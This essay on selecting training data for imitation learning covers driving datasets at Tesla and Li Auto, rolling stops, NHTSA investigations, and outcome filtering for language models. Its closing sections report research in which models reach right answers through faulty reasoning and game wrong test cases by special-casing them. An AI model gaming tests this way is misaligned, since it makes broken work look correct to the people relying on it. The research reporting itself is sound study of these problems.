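Suppose a junction has four exits and the ideal policy always takes the ring road. A driver with an expertise of 0.8 takes the ring road 85% of the time and each of the other exits 5% of the time. A driver with an expertise of 0.2 takes the ring road 40% of the time and each of the other exits 20% of the time. ILEED estimates the ideal policy and each person's expertise together, by finding the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable. Actions by people with high estimated expertise then count for more in the policy.

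To let expertise vary across situations, ILEED describes each situation by a list of the skills it requires and each person by a matching list of abilities. It multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the results and maps the total to an expertise score from 0 to 1. A driver who is good at parking and bad at motorways can count as an expert only when parking.

Beliaev and colleagues tested this on a sequence of three small computer-generated puzzles, with three simulated demonstrators, each expert at one puzzle. On the other two puzzles, each demonstrator acted well with a fixed probability and randomly otherwise.

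| Chance of acting well outside one's own skill | Average demonstrator's score | Best demonstrator's score | ILEED's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

When each person was good at only one thing, ILEED combined their strengths and did far better than any of them, which no selection of people could do. It did slightly worse than the best demonstrator when everyone was fairly good at everything.

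The evidence from human data is weaker. On robomimic's nut task, ILEED averaged 66.4% over seven groupings of the operators, compared with 61.6% for the clone with memory. But it gained 7 to 8 points when the data came from two operators of similar skill, 3 to 4 points when it came from two skill levels, and nothing when it came from all six operators. If the method worked by telling good operators from bad ones, it would probably gain more when their skills differed. Each result averages only three runs, so the pattern may be chance, but the gain may also come from something other than detecting skill. In this experiment, Beliaev and colleagues gave each operator a single level of expertise, because letting it vary by situation had not helped.

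ILEED did recover a known ranking in chess. It was trained on endgames by players in five rating bands, without access to the ratings or the rules, and its estimates of expertise rose with each band, from 0.921 for the lowest to 0.933 for the highest.

The formula treats every mistake as random, which is a serious limitation for driving data. If seven in ten drivers roll through a stop sign, rolling through looks like the ideal action and the three careful drivers look like novices. Beliaev and colleagues mention other kinds of mistakes as future work. ILEED can also confuse a good policy followed by unskilled people with a more random policy followed by skilled ones. The paper's analysis suggests that this confusion is less likely with more demonstrators.

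If the data include results, a company can estimate the value of individual moments directly, as RECAP does for robots. Mathieu and colleagues did this for their best StarCraft agents. They first trained a network to imitate the recorded players and to predict, from any point in a game, how well those players would go on to do. They then used the predictions to improve the policy's choices. The best agent beat the earlier AlphaStar clone in 90% of games, though it also had an improved network. Methods that tried to predict the new policy's results instead of the recorded players' results performed much worse, and some never won a game against the weakest opponent. StarCraft offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so the data contain no examples of nearly all of them.

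These agents learned from 2.8 million episodes. With 300 human recordings of the nut task, Conservative Q-Learning succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 78% for the clone with memory.

### Choosing the unit

Selecting people makes sense when the company has many ratings of each one. In the earlier example, each courier needed 84 trips before skill affected their five-star rate as much as luck did. Mandlekar and colleagues avoided needing so many ratings by grouping their operators by experience. A courier company could similarly group its couriers by years of service or by their results on a driving test.

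It also helps to have many people to choose from. Suppose 30% of couriers have some habit that is unrelated to skill. If the company clones the best two, there is a 42% chance that exactly one of them has the habit and a 9% chance that both do, so the van could easily show it half the time or always. If the company clones the best 100, the share with the habit will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 30%. A carmaker such as Li Auto, which selects among the owners of its cars, can choose a group that large. But a larger group doesn't help with a habit that the selected people share for a reason, such as training at the same depot.

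Selecting whole episodes works well for short tasks with a clear result, especially when each person has only a few ratings. A driver who chooses the correct lane 90% of the time completes 35% of ten-stretch trips without an error, but only 0.5% of 50-stretch trips. The company can often split a long task into parts that have their own results. If it rates each delivery instead of the whole day, it can keep a driver's good morning deliveries even if the afternoon went badly, and nobody has to estimate the value of each steering movement.

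Selecting moments helps most when tasks are long, when people are good at different things, or when even the best trips contain the same mistake. It requires either a lot of data to estimate values or an expert to review the recordings. Some bad moments are easy to find without either. If the van's log shows that a driver ran a red light, the company can delete those seconds regardless of who was driving or how many stars the trip got.

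A company can combine selection by person, episode or moment. DeepMind selected both people and episodes when it kept only wins by strong players. But each added filter removes a share of the data that remains. If a company keeps half its drivers, then half of those drivers' trips, then half the moments in those trips, it has an eighth of its data left.

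## Selecting drivers for self-driving cars

Carmakers with large fleets record far more driving than they need, so they can discard most of it. Tesla and Li Auto, a Chinese maker of family cars, have both described how they decide what to keep. Tesla had people grade short video clips, while Li Auto looked for owners who drive smoothly. Neither description is detailed, so judging the effects of the two standards requires some inference.

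### Tesla's five-star clips

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. Early versions chose the car's path using rules that engineers wrote. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk*, which Greenspun quotes, describes a project to choose the path with a network that copies human drivers. By early 2023 the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Shroff, who worked on it, expected the network to drive better than the average person because Tesla used recordings of people only "when they handled a situation well".

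Labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips. Musk wanted them to pick out driving worthy of "a five-star Uber driver", and Tesla trained the network on the clips that met this standard.

Musk's phrase suggests a smooth, prompt ride that leaves the passenger relaxed. It doesn't mention the law or people outside the car. A labeler watching footage from the car's outside cameras can't feel a jolt, but can see a cyclist squeezed against a parked lorry, which a passenger looking at a phone would miss. How labelers graded such a clip would depend on their instructions, which may have gone well beyond Musk's phrase.

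Grading by hand is slow. Isaacson reports that the network did not work well until it had learned from a million clips, and became really good after 1.5 million. Suppose labelers spend a minute on each clip they watch and accept one in ten. To find 1.5 million good clips, they would have to watch 15 million, which is about 125 years of full-time work for one person, or five months for a team of 300. Finding enough raw video is much easier, because Tesla had almost two million cars on the road and would need only about eight clips from each.

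### Li Auto's smoothest 3%

In 2024, Li Auto's vice president for smart-driving research, Lang Xianpeng, described a different method in a KrASIA interview, *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*. Li Auto's teams first defined a good driver, using their own subjective evaluations of how a car should perform. Even very skilled drivers fail this standard if they often accelerate or brake sharply, swerve, or trigger automatic emergency braking, in which the car brakes by itself to avoid a collision. Only about 24,000 of the company's 800,000 owners, or 3%, met it. Recordings of their driving, together with good recordings that Li Auto already had, supplied millions of clips, each several seconds long.

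A car can detect sharp braking and swerving, so a standard like this is easy to apply to every owner. Lang said that many people buy a Li Auto for its fridge, television and large sofa, and these customers presumably want the gentle ride this standard favors.

But how often people brake hard depends partly on where they drive. Suppose a careful driver has to brake hard on average once every 2,000 km in a crowded city and once every 20,000 km on open roads, and a company keeps only the drivers who cover 2,000 km without a hard stop. About 37% of careful city drivers would pass, compared with 90% of equally careful drivers on open roads. If half the drivers are in each place, city drivers would make up only 29% of those kept. Comparing drivers with others in similar traffic would correct much of this. Li Auto may do this, but Lang did not mention it.

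Such a standard also treats a hard stop for a child the same as a hard stop for a traffic light the driver noticed late. Lang said that drivers fail if they do these things "frequently", so one emergency doesn't necessarily disqualify a driver. But the drivers who qualify will tend to have fewer emergencies in their recordings, and a strict cutoff can leave a clone with almost no examples of a rare situation.

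The table shows how the two standards probably treat some common and some rare behaviour. The entries are inferences from what Isaacson and Lang describe, and either company may have other checks.

| Behaviour | Tesla's graded clips | Li Auto's selected drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Braking gently in traffic | Favoured | Favoured |
| Rolling slowly past a stop sign at an empty junction | Penalised only if labelers look for it | Not penalised |
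| Driving smoothly at 10 mph over the limit | Penalised only if labelers check the limit | Not penalised |
| Passing a cyclist too closely | Visible to labelers | Not penalised |
| Braking hard for a child | Can count as handling the situation well | Counts against the driver |

Tesla's method looks better for emergencies because a labeler can judge whether the driver reacted well to each one. Li Auto's method is cheaper and more consistent, but it selects drivers, so it also keeps any habit most smooth drivers share, such as driving slightly over the speed limit.

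### One driver in 200 stops fully

In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of FSD, which relied on the new approach. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, describes how the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team and was in the car with Musk, cited Tesla's data and said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs.

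If this figure is right and Tesla's recordings contain the same proportion of full stops, they contain 199 rolling stops for every full stop. Filtering multiplies the odds of an action by the ratio of its pass rate to the alternative's, so if full stops pass twice as often as rolling stops, almost 100 rolling stops will remain for every full stop. The table's right-hand column gives the largest share of stop-sign clips that a filter could keep, which it would reach if every full stop passed.

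| How many times as often full stops pass | Full stops' share of the kept clips | Most clips the filter can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 10% |
| 199 | 50% | 1% |
| 19,701 | 99% | 0.5% |

Full stops would make up half of the kept clips only if they were 199 times as likely as rolling stops to pass. Ratings based on a general impression of good driving are very unlikely to produce such a difference. They might even favor rolling stops, which are quicker and need less braking. If full stops passed half as often as rolling stops, their share would fall to 0.25%.

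Selecting people doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose one driver in 200 always stops fully and nobody else ever does. If a company kept only the best 3% of drivers and all the full stoppers qualified, they would make up only 17% of the group.

A modest increase in the share of full stops may not change the car's behaviour. A policy that always takes its most probable action rolls through every stop sign until full stops become the majority. If the data contain equal numbers of full stops and rolling stops, and rolling drivers cross the line at 4 mph, a network that predicts the average human speed would cross at 2 mph, which is neither legal nor what most people do.

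Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, has argued that a network trained to predict human driving can't tell common but incorrect behaviour from rare but correct behaviour. Rolling stops are a good example of the common but incorrect kind. Ratings can help distinguish them from full stops, but only if the ratings are about the stop itself and the difference in pass rates between full and rolling stops is very large.

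### Extra examples or an explicit rule

Since ordinary filtering can't do this, a company has to intervene more directly. It could delete the seconds around every rolling stop, leaving only the full stops to copy, which would be 5,000 out of a million stop-sign clips. Or it could oversample the rare full stops by repeating them or giving them more weight. Counting each full stop 199 times brings their share up to half, and counting each one 19,701 times brings it up to 99%.

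Oversampling can go wrong if people stop for reasons other than the sign. Suppose 200,000 of the million clips show another car or a pedestrian crossing ahead, and 4,000 of the 5,000 full stops happen in those clips. The other 1,000 happen at empty junctions, where 799,000 drivers roll through. If the company counts each full stop 199 times, full stops make up 50% of the weighted data, as intended. But the clone will stop fully on about 80% of its approaches when someone is crossing and only about 20% when the junction is empty, so it has mainly learned to stop for other cars and pedestrians. The company would need to set the weights for empty and busy junctions separately.

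According to Kothari, Musk said that Tesla had "artificially" trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Tesla may have used extra examples, simulated ones or an added penalty. The rolling stop showed that the training had not fully worked by the day of the livestream. The car also almost drove through a red light before Musk took over.

The other option is a written rule, such as one that keeps the brakes on until the wheels have stopped. Such a rule needs no recordings of people stopping, and engineers can check it directly. Li Auto uses some written rules as a backup, though Lang's example was a rule to prevent extreme control, such as turning the steering wheel by 180 degrees, rather than a rule about stopping. Li Auto had reduced its driving code from about 2 million lines, in the version that used maps, to 200,000. Lang explained that changing one rule often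 fixed one case and broke another. That is a good reason not to write rules for all of driving, but a rule about stopping at a stop sign affects far fewer situations than one about merging.

### When rolling through was a feature

Tesla's engineers programmed its cars to drive past stop signs without stopping before the cars learned to do it from graded clips. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla told owners that a 2020 software version had introduced a function that let the car cross an all-way stop (a junction where traffic from every direction has to stop) at up to 5.6 mph without stopping.

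The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, lists seven conditions for the function to work. The driver had to have enabled it in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The car also had to have a clear enough view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

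The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, treated this as a safety defect. Tesla recalled 53,822 cars (NHTSA, 2022) and removed the function in an update that began in February 2022. Musk disagreed that it was dangerous, writing in a post that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022).

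A larger recall a year later covered all 362,758 vehicles with the test version of FSD. According to Fortune (2023), the reasons included incomplete stops, driving straight on from a turn-only lane, and not always following speed limits.

Neither recall is evidence against Tesla's clip grading, because both came before the version 12 demonstration. Musk said that version 11 still had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written control code. The first recall concerned a deliberate feature with an on-off switch. The later software could learn to roll through stop signs without such a feature, because nearly all the human drivers in the recordings did so. This is probably why it happened in Palo Alto, although one incident can't prove it. A learned habit is harder to remove than a feature with a switch, since it can return whenever the company trains a new network on ordinary driving.

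The two episodes also show that Tesla and NHTSA had different success criteria. Musk judged a rolling stop by whether anyone was nearby to hit, while NHTSA required the car to stop even at an empty junction. A labeler who shared Musk's view would give a careful rolling stop a good grade, so a filter working as intended would keep it, and the car would learn to break the law.

### Speeding and the allocation of attention

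In May 2026, Reuters published an investigation based on interviews with nine former Tesla labelers and a former self-driving engineer. By then, labelers in Utah were reviewing clips of FSD itself, marking good and bad driving and reporting problems to engineers. Five of the former employees said that clips regularly showed FSD speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated this as a low priority. One recalled cars exceeding the speed limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max". Another described a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

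Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla didn't respond to its detailed questions. The accounts come from former employees who saw only the clips managers assigned them. Five matching accounts are still fairly good evidence of Tesla's priorities, but they don't show what caused the speeding. Tesla chose to offer an aggressive mode, so fast driving in that mode may have nothing to do with which human clips it selected. In other modes, the network may have misread a sign, followed a speed setting or copied people who speed.

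Even if labelers ignore speeding, the filter can make it more common, as with the couriers' blocked cycle lane. Suppose drivers exceed the limit in 60% of clips from an open road. Labelers slightly prefer driving that keeps up with traffic, so they accept 55% of the clips with speeding and 45% of the rest. Speeding then appears in about 65% of the accepted clips.

Managers' choices about which problems to work on also affect training. Four former employees told Reuters that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project followed a video in which sunlight reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Another, on railway crossings, followed news reports of cars failing to stop at them. This is a reasonable way to learn about faults that internal tests have missed. But faults that make dramatic videos will tend to get labelers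 before common, less dramatic ones such as speeding, which usually doesn't look dramatic unless there is a crash.

An earlier account suggests that some drivers' recordings also got extra attention. Electrek (2024) summarises a Business Insider report based on conversations with more than a dozen current and former Tesla employees, all but one anonymous. They said that staff examined clips from Musk's own cars meticulously and gave data from YouTubers and other high-profile drivers "VIP" treatment. If these drivers recorded 1% of all clips and staff reviewed their clips ten times as often as other people's, they would supply about 9% of the reviewed clips, and their usual roads would count for much more than other people's. The videos they publish would also become a poor guide to how FSD drives elsewhere.

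Li Auto's head of smart-driving technology, Jia Peng, spent a week testing FSD on each American coast and found that drivers had to take over much more often in places such as New York and Boston. This could reflect a bias towards the roads used by Californian executives and influencers, or those cities could be harder to drive in. Jia's explanation was that the network was too small to handle such complex roads.

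Tesla focused on particular places more openly before it launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Three of the former employees told Reuters that the Utah team doubled to about 300 people in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on it. Staff filmed the service area extensively, labelled its traffic lights and road signs, and trained the software on specific manoeuvres on particular streets. This is sensible for a service confined to those streets, because the training data should match the roads where the car will drive. Performance there is weak evidence of how the same software would do elsewhere. Four of the former employees thought expanding safely could take years.

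### The investigation into traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It records 58 reports of violations, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

Many of the reports are about red lights. In six, a car entered a junction on red and crashed, and four of those crashes injured people. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action to address the problem at that junction. Other reports describe cars crossing a double yellow line, turning into the wrong side of the road, or going straight on from a turn-only lane.

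At least some of the cars seem to have stopped fully at the red light and then driven on. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news post, presents this as a sign that the software made a wrong decision, not that the cameras missed the light. That is possible, but the software could also have mistaken another lane's green arrow for the car's own signal. NHTSA also received complaints that FSD had failed to correctly detect the state of a traffic light.

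In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information that could distinguish between these explanations. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires a timeline of every alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that includes what the system perceived, whether that perception was accurate, and what the car planned to do. If the software correctly identified a red light and planned to drive through it, the way the network learned to plan may be at fault. The grading of human clips is a less likely cause if the software saw a green light that wasn't there. By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, and it had added railway crossings to the investigation.

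Tesla asked NHTSA for more time. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla had found these records by searching for words people might use to describe a traffic violation, and it explained that the search returned many unrelated records. A second NHTSA memo with the same title, from March, gave Tesla until 17 April to supply its last details about the crashes.

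Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*, that the investigation was still open in early September 2026. Sina reported that month that it was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and that there had been no recall. NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation into crashes in poor visibility, such as fog and sun glare, to an engineering analysis.

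NHTSA is also considering a September 2026 petition to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) lists four incidents and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Three of the four incidents come from social media videos that the petitioner supplied. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calculates that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or reject the petition. Videos from the Austin launch in 2025 had already shown robotaxis driving over the limit.

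None of this links a violation to Tesla's choice of training clips. To establish a link, investigators would need to know how often the violation occurs in the recordings before and after grading, and whether a network trained without the clips that show it still produces the violation. A method like the one Agia and colleagues used to trace a robot's failures could identify clips that may be responsible. The number of complaints doesn't show how often the cars commit a violation, since many drivers who notice one will never report it.

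### The case for strict selection

The companies have good reasons to filter. A model that imitated every owner would drive like the average one, who is sometimes tired, impatient or looking at a phone. Musk said during the 2023 livestream that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. Lang likewise said "Garbage in, garbage out", explaining that a network that turns sensor data directly into a path depends entirely on its data for its abilities.

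Strict cuts often fail because they leave too little data to learn from, but this is much less of a problem with a large fleet. Li Auto rejected 97% of its owners and still had 24,000 drivers, so collecting a million clips would require only about 42 from each. Rare events remain a problem because even a fleet of this size may have few recordings of events such as a child running out from behind a bus at night.

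A human grade can also capture things that are hard to put in a formula, such as whether a driver let another car merge at the right moment. A rule about the size of the gap will be wrong in some traffic, but most experienced drivers can recognise a good merge.

Neither Musk nor Lang gave a comparison between a network trained on the selected driving and one trained on all of it. In earlier experiments with human-operated robot arms, dropping the weaker demonstrations made little difference or slightly reduced success. Those datasets had hundreds of recordings rather than the millions available for cars, so the results may be weak evidence about driving. The best argument for filtering driving data is that some dangerous habits are common among human drivers, so adding more recordings won't dilute them. This is also a reason to choose a filter that targets those habits rather than a general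 standard of smooth or pleasant driving.

Tesla's crash statistics don't settle the question. Tesla claims that FSD is about seven times safer than the average human driver, but Reuters found that the company compared Tesla crashes severe enough to set off an airbag with a national figure that includes milder crashes. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, compared only airbag crashes for Reuters, using the data behind Tesla's earlier claim of a tenfold advantage. He found that Teslas using FSD or the older Autopilot system travelled about three times as far between these crashes as the average vehicle.

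Benedetti warned that this does not make FSD three times safer. The average Tesla is about four years old and the average American vehicle almost thirteen, and newer cars have more safety equipment. People also use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are less common, and can take over when it drives poorly. Even a perfect comparison would measure the combined effect of the software, the car and the supervising driver, so it couldn't show how much of the benefit came from selecting good clips.

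### Learning from takeovers and simulation

Carmakers now collect ratings on their own software's driving as well as on people's. When a driver takes over from Li Auto's software, the car automatically sends back the recording. A "world model", a network that generates artificial driving scenes, creates similar situations, and engineers search the existing database for related examples to train on. Li Auto releases the next version only after it corrects the original mistake and then passes a broader set of tests. Lang wanted this loop to run without human involvement. Tesla also tracks takeovers. Two large screens in its Utah office showed how far FSD drove between takeovers, and one former employee told Reuters that the figure went "up and down like the stock market".

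Takeovers provide examples that strictly selected human drivers would not, such as how to recover after the car has drifted too close to a kerb. But drivers take over only when something feels wrong to them. If only people who would have stopped fully themselves intervened when the car rolled past a stop sign, then by Elluswamy's figure there would be one takeover for every 200 rolling stops, and the other 199 would look like successes. Owners who speed will also let the car speed.

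Li Auto has another source of information about the law: a larger network, trained on traffic regulations, driving-test material and teaching videos, that runs alongside the fast network that chooses the car's path. The larger network gives advice three or four times a second in complicated situations, while the fast one runs more than ten times a second. This advice could teach the car about a rule that hardly any driver obeys, but whether it does depends on how much the fast network's training lets the advice override what drivers usually do.

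Raters can also score possible reactions to a situation instead of scoring drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did this in its Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (2025). The dataset has 4,021 driving segments with situations that each occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. For the segments used in testing, raters scored several paths the car could take next, and a model does well if its planned path is close to one they scored highly. A hard stop for a child is then compared only with other reactions to that child, so it no longer counts against the driver. The dataset is far too small to teach a car to drive, and a short planned path doesn't show what would happen after the car followed it. It is more useful for checking whether a network that learned from smooth, ordinary driving can also handle rare situations.

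A company can also let the software practise in simulation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), most of them at Waymo, tested this in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human city driving, then combined imitation with reinforcement learning in a simulator, using a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Imitation alone worked well in easy situations, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest situations, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by more than 38%.

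Both carmakers have since moved in this direction. In March 2025, Li Auto announced MindVLA, a new system for which it planned to combine human preference ratings with reinforcement learning in simulated scenes. In a talk that October, Elluswamy described a simulator that generates what Tesla's cameras would see as the car moves, and said Tesla could use it for testing and reinforcement learning.

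If the simulator subtracts points whenever the car fails to make a full stop, this kind of practice can teach the policy to stop nearly every time, even though only one in 200 human drivers did. The reward used by Lu and colleagues would not achieve this, because a car that rolls through an empty junction neither hits anything nor leaves the road.

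## Good results reached by bad means

Suppose the courier company rated every trip correctly, marking a trip as a success only if the right parcel reached the right person on time. The filter would still keep a trip on which the driver misread the address, went to the wrong street and happened to meet the customer there. The clone would then be trained to copy the driver's mistakes, because the rating covers only how the trip ended.

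In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. Every reward was correct, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The clearest experiments on this problem use language models, because these models write out their working, which researchers can compare with the result.

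### Training a model on selected answers

Developers often fine-tune a language model (train it further) on its own correct or highly rated answers. OpenAI did something similar with early instruction-following models such as text-davinci-002, which it trained on answers written by people and on model answers that human labelers gave the top score.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) selected a model's reasoning only by whether it ended in the right answer. They showed GPT-J, a small language model, ten worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They trained the original model on the reasoning they selected, then repeated the process with the new model. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for a GPT-J trained to give answers without reasoning.

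With this procedure, the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. For those, Zelikman and colleagues told the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and deleted the hint before training. Accuracy reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger. But the model was now learning from arguments it had built backwards from a known answer, presented as if it had found the answer by reasoning.

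How much bad reasoning gets through an outcome filter depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of its attempts, gets the right answer on 90% of those, and guesses on the rest.

| Type of answer | Chance of guessing right | Share of kept answers with unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| One of five choices | 20% | 25% |
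| Yes or no | 50% | 45% |

Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions produce many poor explanations, and they call filtering these out an open problem. When they sampled more varied answers, they also got more right answers with wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the model's written working then became nonsense and the model stopped improving. With less varied sampling, though, the filter seems to have improved the reasoning. On questions the model got right both before and after training, people were 30% more likely to rank its reasoning from after training higher.

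*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the company DeepSeek, describes the same method on a much larger scale. DeepSeek first trained a model by reinforcement learning, then sampled several responses to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones. The final training set had 804,745 examples, including 395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in programming, according to the supplement to the published version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Most of the rest were general tasks such as writing.

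DeepSeek also trained smaller models on this set. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning. Selecting by result can produce very capable models.

In most of these cases the model imitates selected outputs of its own, whereas a courier van imitates human drivers. The filtering formula is the same in both cases, and the clone copies every step on the way to the result. Russo treats each word a model writes as an action, so training on a successful answer also copies the mistaken steps in it, just as training on a successful trip copies the driver's tailgating. But a courier's log contains no written reasoning, so the van can pick up bad methods only from what the driver visibly does. A company also can't ask a driver to repeat the same morning ten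 times and keep the best attempt.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found plenty of faulty reasoning behind right answers to problems where the answer is a whole number up to 999, even though the table suggests that lucky guesses should be very rare on such problems. They studied a small model trained with rewards for correct final answers, and sorted the faults in the solutions that reached the right answer into six kinds.

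| Fault | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a condition | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 | Checking n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for every n |
| Miracle step | 21 | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working |
| Unproved assumption | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters |
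| Harmless error | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when only the size of x matters |

Some of these faults matter more than others. A student who forgot to check that x isn't zero might still understand the problem, but one who cancelled the sixes would not.

To investigate the miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working. The right answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems where its solution had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where its solution had other faults. They think the model had probably memorised many of these answers before its mathematics training began. In that case, rewarding correct answers partly rewards memory, which won't help with a new problem.

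Stronger models also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested them on 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right that way. Faulty reasoning lay behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of the 25 from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. These rates are higher than usual because of how the researchers chose the questions, and newer models have since replaced both.

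*FAPO* (2025) found that solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning helped a model improve quickly early in training, when it could produce few sound ones. Later they held it back, because they earned the same reward as sound solutions. Penalising them slowed early progress but led to better results on competition problems.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

In all these cases, the filter kept some faulty work. In the LessWrong forum post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) asked whether a model could learn to cheat from examples in which every final answer was honest.

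The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems in which one of the test cases was wrong. One test, for example, expected the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A correct program fails that test. A program can pass it only by treating those numbers as a special case, which the researchers counted as gaming the tests.

The experiment had three steps.

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution". It gamed the tests in 28% of its answers.
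2. They sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones and removed every answer that gamed a test, using an AI judge and then checking by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction from the examples and trained the model on them. For comparison, they also trained a model with the instruction left in.

On new problems of the same kind, the model trained without the instruction gamed the tests significantly more often than before training, while the comparison model gamed them less often. Training on honest examples with the instruction deleted raised gaming nearly as much as training on examples that kept the instruction and all gamed the tests.

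The researchers attribute this to the reasoning in the honest answers, which was still about gaming. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In the smallest-number problem, the model considered adding a special case to work around the wrong test, then wrote the correct program. Such thoughts are a response to the instruction, so training without it teaches the model to think this way about ordinary programming requests.

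It is less obvious why this should outweigh 146 honest endings. One reader of the post suggested that a model's reasoning habits change more easily than its habits in final answers, and that it tends to act in line with its reasoning. Suppose a model plans to game the tests in 5% of its attempts and carries out half of those plans, so it games them 2.5% of the time. If training raises planning to 32% but cuts the share of plans it carries out to 20%, gaming rises to 6.4%. A model that first planned to game the tests in 90% of its attempts, and also carried out half of those plans, would drop from 45% to the same 6.4%.

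Results from other models fit this pattern. After training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers with the instruction removed, GPT-4o gamed the tests more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, gamed them less. But every model gamed the tests more than it did after training with the instruction left in the examples.

Subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, can't easily explain these results. It works best between copies of the same model, but the effect appears in several different models. It may still have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

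The experiment is consistent with Russo's guarantee, which covers clones that fit the kept data exactly. An exact clone would never game a test here, because the words a model writes fully determine the program. A model trained on 146 examples is only an approximate clone, and this one apparently learned to avoid gaming tests less well than it learned to plan.

A courier company could make the same mistake. Suppose dispatchers tell drivers to finish by noon whatever it takes, but the log doesn't record that instruction. The company deletes every trip with a traffic violation and trains a self-driving van on the rest. The remaining trips are legal, but in them drivers brake late and follow other cars closely. The van would then drive as if rushed even on days with no deadline.

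### Objections and later evidence

Readers of the post questioned whether the examples were free of gaming. ariana_azarbal and colleagues replied that they had searched the answers for warning signs and removed two or three that the AI judge had missed. They said they had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the model only picked one of two programs.

Another reader suggested that the filter mainly removed problems that were easy to game, leaving those where the model talked about gaming but couldn't do it. Sampling ten answers per problem makes this less likely, because even an easily gamed problem usually yields one honest answer.

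The experiment also does not test training on the finished programs without the reasoning. If gaming still rose, the reasoning could not be the whole cause. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable. Longer training might reverse the effect, as one reader expected, because the model would have more chances to learn the honest endings. The result comes from a single type of task, and the researchers say the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models game tests today.

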